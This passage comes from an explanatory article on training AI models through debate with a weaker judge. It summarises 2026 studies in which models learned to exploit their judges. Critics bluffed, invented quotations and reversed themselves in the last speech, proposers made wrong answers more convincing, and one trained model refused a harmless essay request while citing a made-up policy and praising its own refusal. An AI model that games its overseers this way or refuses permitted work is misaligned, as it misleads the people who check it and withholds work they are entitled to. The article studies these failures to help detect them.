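Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique helped the weakened judge but made no difference with the normal one. The weakened judge remained most reliable when Alice could reply, less so when Bob had the last word, and least without a critic. The accuracy of Alice's solutions followed the same order. With a reply, the weakened judge trained her to nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did with a critique alone, even though she also resorted to capital letters and accusations in her replies.

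They also told Alice to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. She started out much less accurate, and sometimes revealed that she was supposed to be wrong. By the end of training she was ignoring the instruction, and her accuracy had reached about the usual peak. With the weakened judge, this happened even when they also told Bob to mislead the judge, although the judge then made more mistakes.

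This is somewhat encouraging, but Kenton and colleagues call it a relatively mild test, because an instruction is easy to unlearn when training rewards the opposite behavior. The same pressure made Bob ignore his instruction to be an honest broker. An AI that had acquired a deceptive goal in earlier training might be much harder to change.

### Better answers and worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In one version of their debate, the critic spoke once; in a longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again. Proposal accuracy rose in every run, and both versions of debate ended with accuracy between that of the one-sided baseline and that of RLVR. When they replaced the judge with a copy of the original Qwen3 model, all the methods did about equally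 well.

In the longer version, however, the small judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language. It often agreed with the proposer at first, then attacked the proposal in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer answer.

Answers can improve even while the judge keeps rejecting correct ones, because the training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that earned more reward than average. A correct attempt can lose most of its debates and still earn more reward than the wrong ones.

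| | Before the critic learns to bluff | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts correct proposals | 90% | 30% |
| Judge accepts wrong proposals | 50% | 5% |
| Advantage of being correct | 40 points | 25 points |
| Judge accuracy, if 70% of proposals are correct | 78% | 50% |

After the change, the judge does no better than chance. But a correct proposal is six times as likely to win as a wrong one, so training still favours correct answers, though the signal is weaker.

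The advantage of being correct is Youden's $J$. If the critic became so effective that the judge rejected everything, $J$ would be zero and the proposer would have nothing to learn from. A positive $J$ doesn't guarantee progress, because a confident wrong answer can score higher than a plain correct one when a confident tone adds more to the reward than correctness does. Something like this probably happened in Kenton and colleagues' baseline.

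### Why the two experiments came out differently

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Questions | Hard, with room to improve | Easier, largely mastered before training |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or very roughly 600 words |
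| Judge during training | Stayed about as reliable | Rejected more correct proposals |
| Proposal accuracy | Rose, then held steady | Rose |

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debate. The critic gains only when the judge rejects a proposal, and it always speaks last. They suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They aren't sure whether these changes would keep working or the critic would find subtler tricks.

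These rules can't be the whole explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' Bob had both advantages in the main experiment and their judge held up. They point instead to the easier questions and the cap on the model's reasoning. Their explanation might account for why accuracy rose in every run, even with a poor judge, since the model may partly have been learning to fit what it already knew into 768 tokens. It explains the judge's errors less well.

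The word limit seems a better explanation for those errors, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also overwhelmed the judge when it had no word limit. The judge's ability probably matters too, since their weakened judge believed made-up quotations despite the word limit, and Wells and colleagues' stronger judge got worse more slowly than the weak one. Varying the word limit and the judge separately, on the same questions, would show how much each contributes.

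Wells and colleagues present their results as an illustration rather than a firm comparison. The curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts.

### If developers keep only the proposals

Both groups expect developers to discard the critiques, so a dishonest critic is more tolerable. Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues one side as strongly as possible regardless of the truth.

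But the critic's behaviour can still cause problems during training. A developer without an answer key who saw the judge approving fewer proposals couldn't tell whether the solutions had got worse or the critic had become more aggressive. Bluffs also take up space that Bob could use to explain real mistakes, especially when he has only 150 words.

A more serious objection is that the developer doesn't really discard Bob, because the same model plays both roles. Rewarding Bob for inventing errors also changes the model that writes Alice's answers. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards mainly because they worry that bad behaviour will spread. A coding agent rewarded for tampering with its tests might start to act as if the ends justify the means in general. The same worry should apply to a model rewarded for bluffing as Bob. Accuracy on mathematics problems can't show whether the bluffing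 spreads. Training Alice and Bob as separate models would avoid the risk but double the memory needed.

### More convincing wrong answers

A model can exploit its judge much more when it has no opponent. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. Zhou calls this self-play, but the model does not debate a copy of itself. Only a separate check used the answer key.

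After two rounds of training, the model approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The error rates imply that, per 100 answers, it accepted about 20 right and 52 wrong before training, and about 20 right and 74 wrong afterward. When Zhou rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed, so the judge's reward caused the inflation, rather than the training method.

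The wrong answers also fooled judges that were not used in training, so these judges evidently shared a weakness. A larger Qwen3 model accepted 77% of the wrong answers, up from 57%, and a Gemma model accepted 92%, up from 76%.

Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low, at 20%, by stopping it from reasoning before it answered. Approval can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so the gap can't be large when a model is usually right. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 points after training.

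In this setting, Zhou found that the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before assessing the model's, compared with 72% when its instructions merely told it to recompute the answer. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems. In a programming test, answering first made the weakest judge less reliable, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Requiring the judge to answer first is therefore least useful for problems it can't solve, which are the ones scalable oversight is meant for.

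When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, three of the five runs showed exploitation. A single run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a training method is safe.

### A stronger judge in place of the answer key

For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest scoring the results with a more powerful judge that takes no part in the training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how this can work and how it can fail. They trained models to respond to general requests, such as requests for essays and advice. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. It also provided examples for training the smaller judges that supplied the reward.

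Some of the small judges gave their scores without reasoning first, and in those cases the stronger judge's scores revealed the exploitation. The small judges' scores climbed, in most cases to 9, while the stronger judge's rose and then fell. Training with a larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

When the small judges reasoned first, both sets of scores rose, and the stronger judge's scores jumped after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the higher scores did not reflect better answers. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, a trained Llama 3.1 8B model refused, cited a made-up policy against writing such essays, and praised its own refusal. All of the more than 100 responses they inspected used the same strategy. The stronger judge kept giving these responses high scores even after they rewrote its instructions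 to target the strategy. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark.

The small judges had learned by imitating the stronger judge's reasoning, so they may have picked up its blind spots. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without this imitation, the models fooled only the small judges, and the stronger judge's scores revealed the problem. A hidden judge is therefore safer if it had no role in creating the training judge, although the model also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no such role. People still need to read some of the responses, particularly after a sudden jump in the scores.

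### A debate in which nobody learned

Flat curves can also be misleading. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models on prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the claim where it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim simple enough to check. The estimator has an incentive to give accurate probabilities, and the prover to find inaccurate ones.

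Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou also tracked KL divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. The prover's KL divergence stayed almost flat, so training had barely changed the prover.

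They conclude that the game's incentives don't match what this kind of training can learn, but note that the result doesn't refute the protocol. Even the mismatch is hard to establish from these runs, because the prover hardly changed and so we can't see where the incentives lead. The main experiment used models with only 1 billion parameters and updated the prover once every five rounds, for at most 100 rounds. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, but they were still small, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days.

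In the experiment's comparison run without training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, and the log recorded this as an error of zero, which is a perfect score. Experimenters should count invalid outputs separately. They should also track KL divergence, or test checkpoints against one another, before treating a steady judge as evidence that a protocol resists exploitation.

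### Signs of exploitation in the transcripts

The curves can show that a judge is failing, but an experimenter has to read transcripts from several checkpoints to find out how. These studies suggest some things to look for:

- **Comments on the verdict:** the answer contains praise for itself, imaginary approval from the judge or opponent, or a fake ending followed by a favourable assessment.
- **Invented evidence:** a player cites quotations, rules or errors that don't exist.
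- **Avoiding the task:** the model refuses a harmless request or declares a solvable problem flawed.
- **A critic that never concedes:** it attacks every solution, or agrees at first and reverses itself in the last speech.
- **A passive judge:** its explanations get shorter or simply repeat the solution.

An experimenter can count many of these signs automatically, but their absence doesn't prove honesty. The wrong answers that fooled Zhou's judges were neatly written and shorter than before, and their only errors were in the arithmetic.

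It also helps to check whether the same phrases appear in answers to unrelated questions, because tricks seem to transfer more easily than mathematical skill. When Kenton and colleagues repeated their training with a fifth of the data, the model trained on the answer key did much better on the training questions than on new ones. The gap was smaller for the model trained on the judge's approval without a critic. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across questions, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some of them. A high reward on new questions may therefore show only that the model has learned a trick that works on all of them.

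## Finding out what changed the judge's mind

A judge can accept a wrong answer without being tricked. The honest debater may have missed the best argument, or may have known that the other side was wrong without being able to say where. The judge may have believed the wrong answer before the debate began. Sometimes an error in the answer key makes a correct verdict look wrong. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, so it helps to find out which one occurred.

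| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Ask an expert the question, hiding the label and the verdict | The expert agrees with the judge |
| Prior belief | Ask the judge for an answer before the debate | The judge already preferred the wrong answer |
| Weak honest argument | Replace only the honest speeches with better ones | The judge now gets it right |
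| A flaw nobody could find | Tell the honest debater where the flaw is | The judge now gets it right |
| The judge's own mistake | Read the judge's explanation, and ask for the verdict again | The explanation contains an error that neither debater made, or the verdict keeps changing |
| Exploitation | Remove the suspected trick but keep the argument | The judge now gets it right |

A wrong verdict can have several causes at once, and some wrong verdicts will change when the judge rereads the same transcript. Suppose an experimenter removes the bold type from 100 debates that the judge got wrong, and the judge now gets 15 of them right. If the judge would have got 12 right by rereading the original transcripts, the bold type explains very little.

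### Check the label first

In early 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had pairs of GPT-5 debaters write competing programs for tasks from a version of BigCodeBench. When both programs failed the tests, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after consultancies. They attributed the difference to the judge seeing two confident debaters answer each other's objections and concluding that one of them must be right.

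They also compared these verdicts with the ones the judge gave when it saw no speeches. Consultancies changed 4.6% of verdicts. Debates changed 21%, and 76% of those changes were for the worse, so about 16 verdicts in every 100 got worse and 5 got better. This is good evidence that the debates changed the judge's mind. But whether a change is for the worse depends on the label, and BigCodeBench's labels were often unreliable, so some of the judge's "mistakes" were probably correct verdicts. In one task that Elasky and colleagues later examined, the test file used a variable it never defined, so every program failed.

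### When nobody can find the flaw

An honest debater can lose even after arguing as well as anyone could. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human judges and debaters, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and made ambiguous claims, and the researchers found rules to deal with both. To counter ambiguity, for example, they let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent, which hadn't seen the later debate and so couldn't adjust its meaning to fit it. But they found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments.

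In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong. One of Barnes and Christiano's examples, slightly adapted here, uses a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater can prove that the number isn't prime with a standard test, which doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater argues that it *is* prime, in two steps:

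1. It has no factors between 1 and some large number $X$.
2. It has no factors between $X$ and its own square root.

One of these steps must be false, but the honest debater can't always identify which one. If they could, they could narrow down the range until they found the factors, which isn't feasible for a number this large. They can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

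Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof. Their physics debates were more worrying because they saw no such difference between the honest and dishonest arguments. They also describe a general recipe in which the dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and is about 50% likely to be true otherwise. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way, and so on. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything, without needing to know which claims are false.

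Checking a few steps of a long argument doesn't help much. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length would pass the same check, so the judge can rarely tell the flawed argument from the honest one.

Irving and colleagues' PSPACE result avoided this problem by assuming perfect debaters, who can always find the flaw. For debaters with limited computing power, Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is very restrictive because an AI may reach an answer in a short computation that only another AI could check, while a version that people could check may be too long for the AI to write out.

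Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Guan and Hou tried to train, is one attempt at a solution. According to Holland and colleagues' summary of the theory, it lets an honest debater win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one uses, if the argument is stable. Roughly, this means that small errors in the estimated probabilities don't overturn the conclusion.

An experimenter can test for obfuscation on questions where the answer key records the flaw, like those that Recchia and colleagues collected. The experimenter first asks the honest debater privately whether the conclusion is wrong and where the mistake is. If the debater is sure the conclusion is wrong but can only guess where the mistake is, the argument is obfuscated for that debater. The experimenter can then tell the debater where the flaw is and run the debate again. If the judge still gets it wrong, the debater's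 failure to find the flaw isn't the only problem. This test will miss the worst cases, where nobody can find the flaw, because experts had to find each flaw to record it in the answer key.

### Does the critic know more than the judge?

Elasky and colleagues tried to work out why debate helps some judges and not others. They compared debate with consultancy in five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The critic was the same model as the proposer and could agree or disagree with the proposer's solution.

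| Debater and judge | Task | Critic's lead over the judge | Judge checks for itself (consultancy) | Judge checks for itself (debate) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 19 | 99% | 98% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 18 | 88% | 91% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 12 | 100% | 100% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | -6 | 82% | 31% | 1.4 |
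| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 1 | 67% | 53% | -0.2 |

The gains and leads are in points of macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong solutions. The critic's lead, calculated from the published error counts, is how much better the critic classified solutions than a judge who saw only the solution.

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two. It mostly helped by making judges accept fewer wrong solutions. With the Gemini models, false acceptances fell from 18.3% of all verdicts to 8.3%, while false rejections stayed below 1%.

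Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, because every debater was, including those in the two pairings where debate didn't help.

A follow-up test supports the first condition. The researchers gave the Qwen3.5-122B transcripts to a judge as capable as the debaters. This judge scored 0.805 after consultancy, compared with 0.692 for the weaker judge, but the score after debate hardly changed, so debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The transcripts were identical, so the difference must come from the stronger judge, which gained less from the critic.

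Debate's advantage also didn't come just from giving the judge more to read. When a second consultant wrote and defended its own solution, the stronger Qwen judge's score rose by 2.1 points, which could easily be chance, and the weaker one's fell by 5.6.

Two transcripts illustrate the second condition. In one, a program had to build a tree of $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The smallest possible total is $2n-1$, but the program accepted any total of $n$ or more. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge traced the program on the question's examples, which all worked, and accepted it. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it independently and tried three nodes with a total of 3. The program built a tree with a total of 5, so the judge rejected the program.

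In the other transcript, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when the input was 0. The gpt-oss-20B judge's reply described a special case for 0 that the program did not contain, and the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

However, there are good reasons to doubt that the successful judges checked the critic. The checking rates in the table cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show what judges did when the critic misled them. In a later update, Elasky and colleagues report the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) separately for when the critic was right and when it was wrong.

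| Debater and judge | Recall when the critic is right | Recall when the critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 88% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 90% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 78% | 52% |

The largest fall is in the pairing where the judge supposedly checked nearly everything. Critics probably make more mistakes on hard questions, which would explain some of the fall. But Elasky and colleagues suspect the judges are mostly rubber-stamping the critic's view. A judge who copies a better-informed critic will become more accurate as long as the critic is honest, and these critics had no reason to lie. The same judge could be easy to exploit if the critic were trained to win.

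Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues call theirs a hypothesis. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the results can't show whether each condition matters on its own. More capable models might simply do better at everything.

The update added mathematics problems, where debate beat consultancy for two of three pairings. One was the gpt-oss pairing, which had gained nothing on code. Its judge scored 0.746 after a debate, 0.682 after a consultancy and 0.750 after seeing only the solution. The critic therefore added nothing, and debate came out ahead only because the consultant's speeches made the judge worse. An experimenter who compared debate only with consultancy would have wrongly credited the critic.

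The judge alone caused some wrong verdicts. In one debate, the proposer and critic rightly agreed that a program was correct, but the judge rejected it because of an imaginary bug that a line in the program explicitly prevented. The judge's instructions were to look for counterexamples, which Elasky and colleagues think encouraged it to invent one.

### What the judge believed beforehand

A judge who is right after a debate may have already known the answer before it. In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues therefore asked every judge for an answer both before and after. They ran five experiments with a total of 507 people, and more than 40 experiments with AI models.

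The experiments used 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics. They first recorded judges' general beliefs about each topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft have ever existed. About half the judges in each experiment started with the true belief and half with the false one. Judges then chose between two more specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

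In the improvement described earlier, 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 were right afterwards. Judges who were less confident beforehand seemed to benefit more from debate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The improvement was statistically significant, but the debate group had started unusually low. Coin tosses would have given 46 right answers out of 92 on average. If many people were guessing, some improvement was likely even if they just guessed again. The final score of 53 isn't clearly better than chance, since guessing would produce a result at least that far from 46 in about one experiment in six. A control group that answered twice with nothing to read in between would show how much of the improvement came from the debate.

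Carro and colleagues also checked whether people had learned about the topic or only which sentence to pick. Another group read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people asked about the debated statement itself, but this wasn't clearly better than chance either.

The AI judges' results show why prior knowledge matters. Claude Sonnet 4, with no beliefs assigned to it, was right 79% of the time after a debate, far more often than the people. But it had been right 85% of the time *before* the debate, probably because it had learned the facts in training. An experimenter who recorded only the final answers would have concluded that Claude judged debates better than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

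To study mistaken judges, Carro and colleagues had to give the models false beliefs, usually by telling them to hold a certain view. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after, with some figures calculated from the published averages.

| Judge and protocol | Given the true belief | Given the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% |
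| GPT-5.2, debate | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

Claude's average accuracy hardly changed with either protocol, but the two protocols had opposite effects on the two groups. Consultancy moved both groups' accuracy towards 50%, as expected if the judge sometimes gave in to a consultant who was right half the time. Debate moved both groups further towards their initial belief, perhaps because the judge could find arguments for it in the transcript. GPT-5.2 did the same, while Gemini corrected some of its false beliefs.

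It isn't clear how much these results reveal about real beliefs. The models had instructions to answer from an assigned perspective but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons, so a model that didn't change its mind may just have been following the first instruction. Recruiting people who already hold a false belief avoids this problem. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* did so by choosing judges with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19.

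Other judges can also change a judge's mind. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to discuss a debate until they agreed, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels that didn't have to agree, outvoted judges switched sides 26% of the time when they were right and 18% of the time when they were wrong. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern. Anyone using a panel should therefore record each judge's verdict before the discussion starts. Human judges did best without any discussion. Their majority votes were right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% afterwards.

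### Fact checks that misled the judge

A 2026 experiment tested whether a judge does better when it can check the debaters' claims, using questions about three fictional worlds. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B could read a description of the world. One argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge couldn't read the description, but it could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported a particular claim and get the answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

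| Fact checks allowed | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | Judge: Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Most of these figures come from 318 debates, but the one for 20 checks comes from only 39. The larger judge made more than four times as many mistakes with one or two checks as with none.

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had got right without fact checks and wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the fact checker had wrongly contradicted the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The fact checker answered "no", but the right answer was "not addressed", because the text mentioned the payment without saying whether anyone disputed it. In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge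 had checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, and then trusted that debater more.

The first problem comes from the fact checker and the second from the judge. An experimenter could separate them by correcting the fact checker's answers by hand and asking the judge for a new verdict. Any remaining mistakes would come from the judge's choice of questions or its reasoning.

The dishonest debater was also suspiciously weak. A judge who knew nothing about these worlds and couldn't check anything still wasn't fooled 98% of the time. In a sample debate, the dishonest debater had to defend the claim that a blockade had weakened one side's economy, but it admitted that the side's iron output had grown larger than its earlier bronze output. Fact checks might be more useful against a dishonest debater that invents better evidence.

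### Changing one thing at a time

The most reliable way to identify a cause is to change it, keep everything else the same, and ask the judge again.

If both debaters argue for each answer in turn, a difference in skill can't explain why one answer keeps winning. Showing the judge the same speeches in the opposite order rules out a preference for whoever speaks first or last. Carro and colleagues showed each debate in both orders. Elasky and colleagues always put the critic's speech after the proposer's, so some of the critic's influence may have come from speaking last. A critique has to follow the solution, but the experimenter could let the proposer speak again after it or add a neutral paragraph at the end.

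Khan and colleagues found that AI judges favoured longer arguments, so they enforced strict word limits. Matching the arguments' lengths rules out the amount of text as an explanation. Setting the limit before the debaters write is better than shortening a finished speech, which can remove its best point.

**Swapping the speakers' names** while leaving their words unchanged tests whether a judge defers to a critic because it is called a critic. A stricter test is to give the judge a critique of a different solution, which should have no effect. Suppose a judge rejects 30% of wrong solutions without a critique, 60% with the right critique and 50% with a critique of another solution. Then 20 of the 30 added percentage points come from the presence of a critic, and 10 come from what the critique says about the solution.

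**Using an unseen judge** rules out a quirk of one particular judge, as Khan and colleagues' extra judges do. The new judge should preferably come from a different model family, because models from one family share blind spots. They may also understand each other's arguments unusually well, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Elasky and colleagues' post.

A reader who already knows that the verdict was wrong will tend to find a reason for it. **Reading the transcripts blind**, with the label, the verdict and the debaters' identities hidden, prevents this. *This House Debates AI*, by Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, used a similar method to compare an AI model with experienced human debaters. Five independent raters read each anonymised debate, chose a winner and scored the debate on 11 qualities. Elasky and colleagues' checking rates come from a single AI reviewer, whose instructions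 depended on whether the verdict was right, and nobody measured how well its ratings agreed with a person's. The gpt-oss judge's fall from 82% to 31% is probably too large for reviewer bias to explain, but bias might explain smaller differences.

Blind readers and the judge can say which argument seemed decisive, but both may be wrong. If they think a confident closing sentence won the debate, the experimenter can test this by deleting the sentence and asking the judge for a new verdict.
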